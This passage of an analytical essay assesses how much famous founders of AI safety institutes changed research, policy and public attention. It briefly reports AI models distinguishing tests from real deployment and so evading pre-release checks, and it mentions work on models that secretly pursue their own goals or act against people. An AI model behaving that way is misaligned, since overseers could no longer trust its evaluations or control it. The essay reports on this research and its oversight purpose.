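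Such customers may have a reason to pay. Patriquin reports that large insurers have been reluctant to cover losses caused by AI. A bank might get better insurance terms if it could show that an independent system checked its agents. Sam Ramadori, LawZero's co-president, said he would still celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. That would count as use of LawZero's research only if those companies had used its methods to make their models safer.

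## How much attention did the moves bring, and what did it change?

Apart from Aaronson's watermark, frontier companies have so far used little of the founders' research. Journalists and governments have shown much more interest in the founders, and some founders wanted that attention. In his 2020 report on CHAI, Russell wrote that "solutions are irrelevant if they are ignored". He also quoted Paul Berg, a Nobel laureate who had helped organise a 1975 meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. Berg believed that scientists from public institutions should work out regulation with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated the research.

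### Counting talks and headlines

CHAI's professors gave hundreds of talks in the four years to 2020. Russell alone reported "hundreds of invited talks and media appearances" in the year to April 2023. Both figures are imprecise, and the second includes media appearances as well as talks, but demand for him had almost certainly grown.

The dates of Russell's media appearances help explain why. CHAI's selection for the period has 37 entries. Five appeared before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, nine between then and 22 March 2023, when FLI published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and 23 in the ten weeks after the letter. Reporters mostly wanted Russell's opinion of events outside his laboratory. Judging by the titles, only one of the 37 entries, a *Financial Times* article about a human beating a Go program, was about a research result.

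His largest audience probably came from *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons that he created in 2017. Jaan Tallinn put its views at more than 75 million.

There are only rough counts of press coverage as a whole. According to a University of Nottingham blog, a search of the news database Nexis on 8 June 2023 returned more than 2,000 articles about AI that used the phrase "existential risk", but this count doesn't show how many were about any of the six founders. Existential risk also did not dominate the news about AI. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which compares coverage across countries, found that news outlets put most emphasis on social, economic and environmental risks.

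### Open letters and speeches

FLI's March 2023 letter, signed by Russell and Bengio, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading company did.

Hinton left Google at the start of May. At the end of that month, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had been a student at CHAI. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement. According to CJR's *John Mecklin on AI as an existential story* (2023), it was kept to 22 words because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it.

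Unlike the signatories of the March letter, those of the May statement got roughly what they asked for. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on how people discuss risk, notes that the question of extinction had come up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had alarmed politicians too. With so many causes in a few months, nobody can say how much of this attention was due to Hinton's resignation or to any one letter.

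In October 2025, Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed another FLI statement, which went further than earlier appeals. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Companies have continued to work towards superintelligence.

Bengio was especially visible in the autumn of 2026. In September he spoke at a meeting at the UN's headquarters to which, according to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), the organisers invited about 300 leaders, diplomats, executives and researchers. He said there that serious danger requires an AI system with the wrong goal, enough ability to pursue it, and surroundings that let it act. His open letter urging researchers to leave frontier companies came out in October, and magazines profiled him and LawZero that autumn.

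That same month, Bengio asked the UN Security Council for much more specific measures than the 22-word statement had (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy, hold a licence and liability insurance, and report security incidents.

### What came of Russell's meetings?

CHAI's 2023 report lists Russell's contacts with officials from Britain, the United States, the European Union, France, Singapore, China and elsewhere. The British Foreign Office consulted him about existential risk from AI in January 2023, and he attended a meeting at 10 Downing Street in March, two days before FLI's letter. These contacts show that governments wanted to hear from him, but not that they did what he suggested.

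The report sometimes overstates Russell's access. Its introduction names Charles Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, among the members of Congress he had engaged with, but for Schumer the dated list has only a meeting with his staff.

CHAI's boldest claim is that Russell was "instrumental" in getting recommender systems classed as "high-risk" in the EU's AI Act. These systems choose which posts and videos people see, and the label brings stricter legal duties. The claim was reasonable when CHAI made it on 31 May 2023. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* (2023) confirms that the text European parliamentarians backed on 11 May classed very large platforms' recommender systems as high-risk.

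But that text was a draft that the Parliament still had to negotiate with the member states and the European Commission. MLex's *EU’s AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions* reports that the amendment was rejected in those negotiations. It adds that some recommender systems could still fall under the Act by another route, which its headline suggests is the provisions on self-employed work. That would be an accident of drafting rather than the change CHAI described. The EU has also postponed the duties for all high-risk systems through an amendment that took effect in July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

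Russell had several calls with parliamentarians and Commission negotiators, so he may well have influenced the draft. The claim that he was instrumental depends on CHAI's own account, and the result did not last.

A second claim concerns a US Supreme Court case about whether platforms should lose legal protection for content that their algorithms recommend. Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at CHAI, co-wrote a brief arguing that liability should depend on whether a platform contributed to harm, not on the type of algorithm it used. CHAI reported that lawyers or judges cited the brief in oral argument and that the Court "ultimately agreed" that making platforms liable for users' speech was the wrong approach. But the Court did not adopt the brief's argument. It declined to rule on the legal protection because it thought the plaintiffs had little or no case anyway.

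Russell may have had a more lasting influence through his work on the definition of AI used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. CHAI mentioned this work only in passing. From January 2023 he met OECD officials several times to revise the definition. The OECD adopted a new one that November, and the AI Act uses a very similar one. How much he contributed to the wording is unknown, but definitions decide which systems a law covers, so even a small contribution could matter more than most of the interviews.

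### Bengio's official posts

Bengio has been more involved in government than the other founders. In 2023, he joined the advisory board of the British body that became the AI Security Institute (AISI), within its first 11 weeks. AISI's *First Progress Report* also mentions newly recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge and four research partnerships. Its first chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, had called in the *Financial Times* that April for slowing the race to "God-like AI". CHAI counted Hogarth's article among Russell's media appearances. The British government was clearly listening to people who shared the founders' worries, but Bengio's seat on the advisory board doesn't show which decisions he influenced.

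Bengio's work for the EU left more of a record. The AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general AI models are capable enough that they could cause harm on a very large scale. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* explains how to comply, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security. Bengio chaired one of the three working groups.

A company that signs the code commits to writing down which risks it would accept and what it would do if a model crossed a given level of danger. It must assess each model before release, confirm its plan at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and report serious incidents. In a statement accompanying Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs say they expected these duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The code is voluntary, since a company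 may comply with the Act in other ways, but leading AI laboratories have signed it, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI.

This is the best evidence that a founder's standing led to something frontier companies use. Still, Bengio was one of nine chairs and vice-chairs, who revised the text over nine months in response to companies, campaigners and other experts. LawZero deserves no credit, because it was only a month old when the Commission published the code in July 2025.

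Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the panel's first assessment, which covers seven areas, from the economy to human rights. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the assessment informed a meeting in Geneva later that July, to which the UN had called all 193 member states.

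In Canada, Yoshua Bengio's standing has brought LawZero a promise of government money. The government plans to work with LawZero, but no Canadian law requires companies to use LawZero's system. So far, the plan supports research and doesn't limit what AI developers may do.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is harder to classify. Governments asked for it at the Bletchley summit, and Bengio has chaired it from the start. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), draws on more than 100 experts. It summarises other people's research on what general AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how developers can manage those risks.

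A writing team of more than 30 people drafted the report. Outside specialists reviewed early versions, then a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on the whole draft. Senior advisers, including Hinton and Russell, also commented, as did reviewers from civil society and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writing team had the final say. Some contributors, such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, are known for doubting dramatic claims about AI, so the report reflects more than the founders' views.

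The report's value is in selecting and weighing evidence for people who have no time to read thousands of papers, so by the tests used for the institutes' other work, it is neither a new finding nor mere publicity. For example, it told ministers that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so tests before release could miss dangerous abilities. It also contained some new material, including scenarios and forecasts based on new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. Such a report can quickly go out of date, and the team published two updates in the year between the first two editions.

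In their report, Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed. A minister could use the report to argue for either course. Yet Bengio, who chairs the report, also asks the Security Council for licences and compulsory insurance. He keeps the two roles formally separate, but an official who hears him in both may find it hard to separate them.

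The British government publishes the International AI Safety Report and provides part of its secretariat. In their forewords, a British minister announced that the report would feature at India's AI summit in February 2026, and an Indian minister said it was intended to help shape national strategies. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* presents the report to Australian readers and names the country's representative on its panel. The United States, home to most of the companies concerned, commented on drafts but declined to back the second edition.

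Governments commission the report, comment on it and circulate it, which is more uptake than most academic papers get. It is much harder to point to a law or a budget that would have been different without it. A summary often works by giving officials from different countries a common set of facts, and that effect would leave few traces even if it were large.

### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

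Critics of the founders often say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and false information. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people.

They assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic risk, another read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The fourth read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious those outcomes would be.

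The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, and the second had 3,000 participants split equally between the United States and Britain. The third, with 4,800 Americans, repeated the earlier questions and separated them more clearly. The table gives the effect of the headlines about catastrophe.

| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
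| Whether AI could cause a catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| Whether AI could cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| How serious present harms would be | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| How likely present harms are | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The asterisks mark effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of the 69 tests would be expected to look significant by chance at the usual threshold.

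The headlines made people modestly more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, but in the third experiment, which used a ten-point scale, this effect was not significant after the correction. Only the −0.42 result supports the critics. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the third experiment, which had more participants and covered more harms per person, did not reproduce it. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so.

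This is good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that hearing about extinction makes individuals care less about bias or misinformation. But people read five headlines once and answered immediately, so years of such coverage could have a different effect.

The experiments also can't show whether a famous name makes a warning more convincing. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closer. It randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts, including an ordinary news article about AI as a baseline and an essay by Russell, chosen partly because experts respect him so highly. But the texts differ in their arguments as well as their authors. A cleaner test would give everyone the same essay and put Russell's name on only half the copies.

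Opinions alone don't determine funding or laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews this dispute, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result about individuals but considers the effect on political agendas, funding and regulation an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

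The evidence from 2023 partly supports both sides. At the Bletchley summit, three of the four discussions about risks were related to extinction, and one covered democracy, rights, fairness and similar subjects. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs. Charities also kept funding work on present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies them, $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. Grants take months to arrange, so the 2023 grant rules out only a sudden collapse in funding.

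Russell's lobbying in Brussels fits poorly with the critics' argument, because the one change in the AI Act that CHAI claimed credit for concerned social media, a present problem.

### Was the attention worth having?

Berg's reasoning is the best case for counting attention as a result. If companies are about to build something dangerous, a warning that leads to early rules may prevent more harm than another theorem. A famous scientist is also unusually well placed to give that warning, because ministers who would never read a paper on assistance games will meet its author. Bengio's work on the European code supports this argument. Russell's record supports it less well, since his most prominent success was later removed from the law.

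The argument assumes that the warning is right. *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, a June 2023 letter by Andrew Ng, shows why some colleagues were uneasy. Ng, who wrote the 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning with Russell, said he respected Bengio and Hinton but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. The 22-word statement could not have helped him, because it gave no reasons. Readers could judge it only by who had signed it, and a Turing Award for making neural networks work does not prove that someone can predict what societies will do with them.

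*Big bang, low bar* answers such critics by arguing that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths, which is a good reason to investigate the risk even for people who think extinction is unlikely. But the argument can't show whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion, and the two would justify very different policies. The International AI Safety Report is a better response to Ng than the open letters were, because it sets out evidence he could dispute.

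Politicians have not simply deferred to the founders. Russell lectured in the House of Lords in October 2022 at its Speaker's invitation. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the Lords later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though a committee added that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

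Other critics think the warnings helped the companies. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which may attract investors. A government preoccupied with future machines may also neglect the ones already on sale. This suspicion is understandable, since the companies' chief executives signed the 2023 statement. Bengio told the Security Council that he understood why people suspected a marketing stunt when companies warned about their own products.

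*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the argument step by step and finds its causal claims weak. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and would also explain the increase in worry. Technology executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from present harms, but it doesn't follow that talk of extinction made those executives prominent.

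The founders ask for licences, insurance and proof of safety before training. These would all be expensive, which also counts against the idea that the founders serve the companies. But large companies could bear the costs more easily than small ones, so strict rules might still protect the market leaders from competition. That would depend on how governments wrote the rules, and on whether the rules applied only to the 5 to 15 companies that the European code's chairs had in mind.

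Attention can also bring in money and people that later produce research. CHAI's June 2023 workshop was its largest ever, with more than 200 participants. The US National Science Foundation had paid for a separate workshop of 51 people in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so the panic of 2023 can't have caused it. LawZero's government funding is a much larger example, though its results are still to come.

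Britain's AI Security Institute is the most convincing case, because it began amid the alarm of 2023 and now employs technical experts who used to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The European code's chairs urged the Commission to copy its success, which they credited to fast hiring, unusually high pay for government jobs, and headhunters who travelled to California to find people. They did not mention the institute's famous advisers, although Bengio was both a chair of the code and an adviser to the institute.

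## Would the research have appeared without famous founders?

Britain might have set up an AI institute after ChatGPT even if no famous scientist had been warning its ministers, and the research might also have appeared without famous founders. Crediting a founder with a result means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the institute or the founder's move to AI risk. Nobody can observe that, so the evidence has to come from eminent scientists in other fields and from safety groups that started without a famous founder.

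The answer also depends on whether one imagines the field without the institute or without its founder. Assistance games and Scientist AI both appeared in print before the institutes that now develop them, so neither idea depended on an institute, though they might not have appeared without Russell and Bengio.

### Scientists who change subject

Scientists who took up AI risk had to change subject, at least in part, and new work usually has less impact after such a change. Ryan Hill and colleagues showed this in *Nature* in 2025 with data on millions of papers and patents. They measured how far researchers had moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in the same person's earlier papers. Impact fell steeply the further people moved, in nearly every field and at every stage of a career. They called this the pivot penalty.

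A famous founder should therefore expect his safety papers to do worse than the work that made his name, but most of the founders who produced technical results had not moved far from their earlier work. Russell had helped start research on inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, and Bengio reused his own methods for weighing many possible explanations. Aaronson built his watermark from pseudorandom functions, a standard tool in theoretical computer science. Of these founders, only Tegmark, a cosmologist, came from a distant field. The penalty may do more to explain why many eminent scientists never made such a move.

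Machine learning is an exception. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed more than 5,000 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences in the decade before deep learning took over the field. It scored each person's new work by its similarity to their earlier work. From 2013 on, a score 0.1 higher was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year, but also with a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower. The drop in citation rank was close to zero until 2015 and then grew.

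The effect is small and may not be causal. When Bao and colleagues matched similar researchers in pairs, the difference in citations shrank to about one percentile point and was no longer statistically significant. Still, it suggests that changing topics can increase citations when the whole field is moving. That fits Bengio in 2023 better than Russell in 2016, when few machine learning researchers were moving towards safety. Successful researchers were also slower than others to change topics, so these founders were unusual, and the average effect may not apply well to them.

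An eminent scientist's career can survive a few poorly received papers more easily than a student's often can. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that people who apply for a doctorate in a new field are at a disadvantage. A recommendation from someone who publishes in that field seems to remove about three quarters of that disadvantage, though this evidence is only suggestive. In 2016 few senior professors published on AI safety, so hardly anyone besides Russell could write such a letter. However, applicants in the study who changed fields and enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to publish exceptional work.

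### Fields that lost a star

Another way to learn what a star scientist does for a field is to look at fields that lost one. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared the narrow subjects these scientists had studied to similar subjects whose stars were still alive.

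After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers on the star's subject, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The total rose by about 5%, which could be chance. The number of outsiders' papers that reached the top 1% for citations increased even more, by about 38%. Most of these authors had published little or nothing on the subject before.

Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a star. The number of papers by outsiders rose by about 13% after the death of a star in the more cited half and by about 4% after the death of any other star, which fits this explanation. The stars had not kept outsiders out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on the main American panels that assess grant applications, and another three had edited journals.

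An earlier study, *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008), examined 112 unexpected deaths of star scientists and found that collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% and did not recover. This is much less than 20.7%, probably because the larger figure counts only papers on the star's own subject, and some collaborators moved to other subjects.

These results suggest that a famous founder helps the people around him and discourages others from trying different ideas. CHAI's students did publish steadily, but there is little sign that Russell discouraged other approaches. Ryan Carey published his objection to the off-switch result in 2017, and most safety groups founded since then work on something other than assistance games.

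The comparison is weak because the star scientists who died had led established fields, while Russell entered a field with few researchers to deter. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields organised differently from the life sciences.

### What the founders left behind

The deaths in the life sciences may be a better guide to what the founders' old fields lost. If deep learning is like the life sciences, Bengio's move set back some of his former collaborators while other researchers filled the gap. The gap was small anyway, since the three leading machine learning conferences now accept thousands of papers a year. Hinton had already said he was getting too old for detailed technical work, so the field probably lost few new results when he resigned.

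Aaronson's leave may have mattered more, because far fewer people work on quantum computing theory. But it lasted only two years, and his group in Austin still works on theoretical computer science. Neither Russell nor Rees had to give up his old subject to found a centre.

Unlike a scientist who has died, one who changes subject can still advise former colleagues and write occasional papers in his old field. Anyone who thinks more capable AI is dangerous might also see it as a benefit that Bengio wrote fewer deep learning papers.

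### What prestige adds

Prizes offer a way to measure how much a scientist's reputation helps their work. According to MIT News, Pierre Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang studied life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private research organisation, had appointed to the prestigious position of investigator. They took 3,636 papers that these scientists had published before their appointments and paired each with a paper by a scientist who had won a different early-career award. The two papers in each pair had appeared in the same journal at the same time and had been gathering citations at the same rate.

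According to MIT News, the appointment raised citations by 12% above the expected level. Recent papers benefited most, and the effect was nearly twice as large in lower-profile journals. It was also larger for papers in new areas and for less established scientists. The papers had not changed, so readers seem to rely on an author's standing when work is hard to judge.

AI safety was new and hard to judge in 2016, so Russell's name probably brought CHAI's early papers some extra readers. But a 12% increase would not make an ignored paper influential. It also isn't evidence about whether someone else would have written the paper.

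Whole topics also grow after prizes. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) covers more than 11,000 topics and compares each topic associated with a prizewinner with five others that had grown in the same way for the previous ten years. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics had 40% more papers and 37% more newcomers than the others, and had gained 47% more of their discipline's most cited scientists. Funding did not explain the difference in the medical topics where Jin and colleagues could check it.

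They do not claim that the prizes caused this growth, and prize committees may be good at choosing topics that are about to grow quickly. If recognition does draw people to a topic, a famous founder might have the same effect as a prize. But prizes reward existing results, and AI safety had few of those in 2016. Hinton and Bengio won the Turing Award for deep learning, so by this reasoning their award should have drawn people to deep learning rather than safety.

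### Groups without famous founders

Several well-known safety groups began without a famous scientist. The table compares five of them with CHAI and LawZero, using the September 2025 estimates of staff size in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*.

| Group | Founded | Technical staff | A well-known contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | 2016 | 10 | Assistance games |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | 10 | "AI control", ways to use a model safely even if it is working against people |
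| MATS | 2021 | 20 | Training for new safety researchers, who have led many conference papers |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | 5 | Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of AI models' knowledge, made with Scale AI |
| METR | 2023 | 31 | A measure of how long a task AI agents can complete |
| Apollo Research | 2023 | 19 | Tests of whether models secretly pursue goals of their own |
| LawZero | 2025 | 10 | The safety theorem for Scientist AI |

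The staff figures are rough because the analysis relies on the groups' websites. A CHAI researcher said the centre had about 18 technical staff, not 10. He also pointed out that the count misses people who work on safety without using that label, especially at universities.

Subject to those limits, the analysis's estimate for the field is about 600 full-time technical researchers, up from about 300 in 2022. CHAI, LawZero and Tegmark's group had 25 of them, or about 4%. The share is about 5% if the CHAI researcher's figure is used.

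The younger groups have had more success with frontier companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have let METR and Apollo test new models and published some of the results. Google DeepMind's 2025 research plan includes monitoring a model that may be working against people, which is the problem Redwood studies. CHAI is five to seven years older than these three groups, but no company is known to have adopted one of its methods as directly.

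METR's work shows that a safety group does not need a famous founder to produce something companies use. But the comparison is partly unfair to CHAI, which could not have done that work in 2016 because no company had a language model that could carry out long tasks.

Some of these groups have ties to CHAI. A former CHAI student directs the Center for AI Safety, a former intern founded METR, and MATS employs another former student. If CHAI made these people better researchers, it deserves some credit for their groups' work. Redwood and Apollo are better comparisons because their founders did not come from CHAI.

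### Would someone else have written the papers?

In his argument with Riedel over the 2020 database, Jacob Steinhardt granted that papers similar to Hendrycks's would probably have come out within three years anyway. But he thought it unreasonable to require that no similar paper would have appeared in that time, and believed that most of the CHAI and DeepMind papers in the database would fail that test too.

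The two men partly agreed. Steinhardt accepted that people should be less excited about a paper that would probably have appeared soon anyway. Riedel was open to crediting early papers with starting an important line of work, but said that as a layman he could not tell which ones had done so.

Steinhardt offered no evidence for his guess of three years, but it is still a useful way to think about credit. If a result would have appeared three years later without its author, the author contributed three extra years to use it and build on it. For the off-switch game, those years had little practical value because nobody could apply the result to a real system. But critics could start finding its flaws earlier, which has some value if powerful AI arrives soon.

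The founders' results probably differ a good deal by this measure:

- **The watermark** would have had a substitute almost at once. A team at the University of Maryland published the rival scheme, which favours some groups of words, in January 2023, two months after Aaronson's lecture. The team may have known that he was working on the problem, but his lecture had not given it the method.
- **Directions for truth** inside language models were already a research topic when Marks and Tegmark wrote about them in 2023. Collin Burns and colleagues, including Steinhardt, had published a method for finding such directions in December 2022.
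- **The assistance game** had a close relative in the model that Alan Fern and colleagues published in 2014. The analysis of the off switch might have taken longer to appear, though MIRI's researchers were already working on machines that accept correction.
- **Bengio's safety theorem** seems the hardest to replace. Researchers at Oxford had discussed "oracle" AI, which only answers questions, in 2012, but no other group appears to have been close to the same mathematical argument.

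A result can be hard to replace because it takes rare ability or because hardly anyone else thinks it is worth pursuing. We can't tell which is true of the theorem until someone manages to estimate its two quantities for a real system.

### Early respectability or ChatGPT?

The argument that famous founders mattered depends mostly on the years when the field was small. Of the roughly 70 technical groups in the 2025 analysis, 13 date from before 2020, and CHAI was one of the few at a leading university. A student who wanted a doctorate in AI safety needed a professor willing to supervise it, and Russell could also offer a degree that mainstream employers respected.

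Funding was also harder to find. Bao and colleagues cite several studies in which grant reviewers marked down novel proposals and favoured extensions of existing research. A famous scientist can avoid these reviewers by going straight to a donor, as Russell did with Open Philanthropy.

Bengio had also built support for an unpopular approach before. In 2013 he and Yann LeCun helped found a deep learning conference, which within a few years was one of the three most influential in machine learning.

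LawZero's government funding is the clearest case of money that a less famous founder probably could not have raised. The full C$300 million would be about US$219 million at the exchange rate used earlier. Assuming a technical researcher costs US$300,000 a year, that could pay for 730 researcher-years, more than the whole field worked in 2025, but much of the money will probably go to computing instead.

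Private donors no longer seem to need a famous name. FAR.AI, which Adam Gleave co-founded while still a doctoral student, raised about as much as LawZero started with. But his time with Russell may have reassured donors, and they might have given less to someone without that connection.

The case against crediting the founders is that the field would have grown anyway. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) finds that publications have grown at an increasing rate since 2016, the year CHAI opened, but the researchers assume that part of the growth came from the spread of deep learning. Companies also have reasons to pay for safety research, because customers want models that follow instructions and don't embarrass them. By the 2025 estimate, Anthropic had 40 technical safety researchers, more than CHAI, LawZero and Tegmark's group combined.

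GPT-3 is a more likely cause of the early part of this growth than ChatGPT, which people often credit. A third of the technical groups in the analysis date from 2021 and 2022, but OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022. GPT-3 came out in 2020 and helped to change Aaronson's mind.

A forecast from 2022 gives a rough idea of how much later events added. Based on a curve fitted to the field's growth up to then, it implied 484 technical researchers in 2025. The new count is 604. The extra 120 include any researchers added by ChatGPT, larger company budgets, Hinton's resignation, the open letters and everything else the curve did not anticipate. Some may simply belong to groups missed in 2022. The founders' public warnings can therefore explain only part of a fairly small excess over the forecast.

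Their earlier influence could have been larger, because small changes in timing matter in a growing field. The number of technical researchers grew by an estimated 21% a year, according to the analysis. If the same growth had started one year later, there would have been about 500 researchers in 2025 instead of 604. If Russell and the other early founders brought the field forward by a year, they added about 100 researchers, at least three times as many as worked in CHAI, LawZero and Tegmark's group combined.

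Nobody has shown that famous scientists drew more people into AI safety research, and the field's growth curve would look much the same if they had not. Any such effect probably came before 2021, when few others were recruiting. Safety fellowships now reject far more applicants than they accept, so another famous scientist joining the field would do little to increase the number of people who want to work in it.
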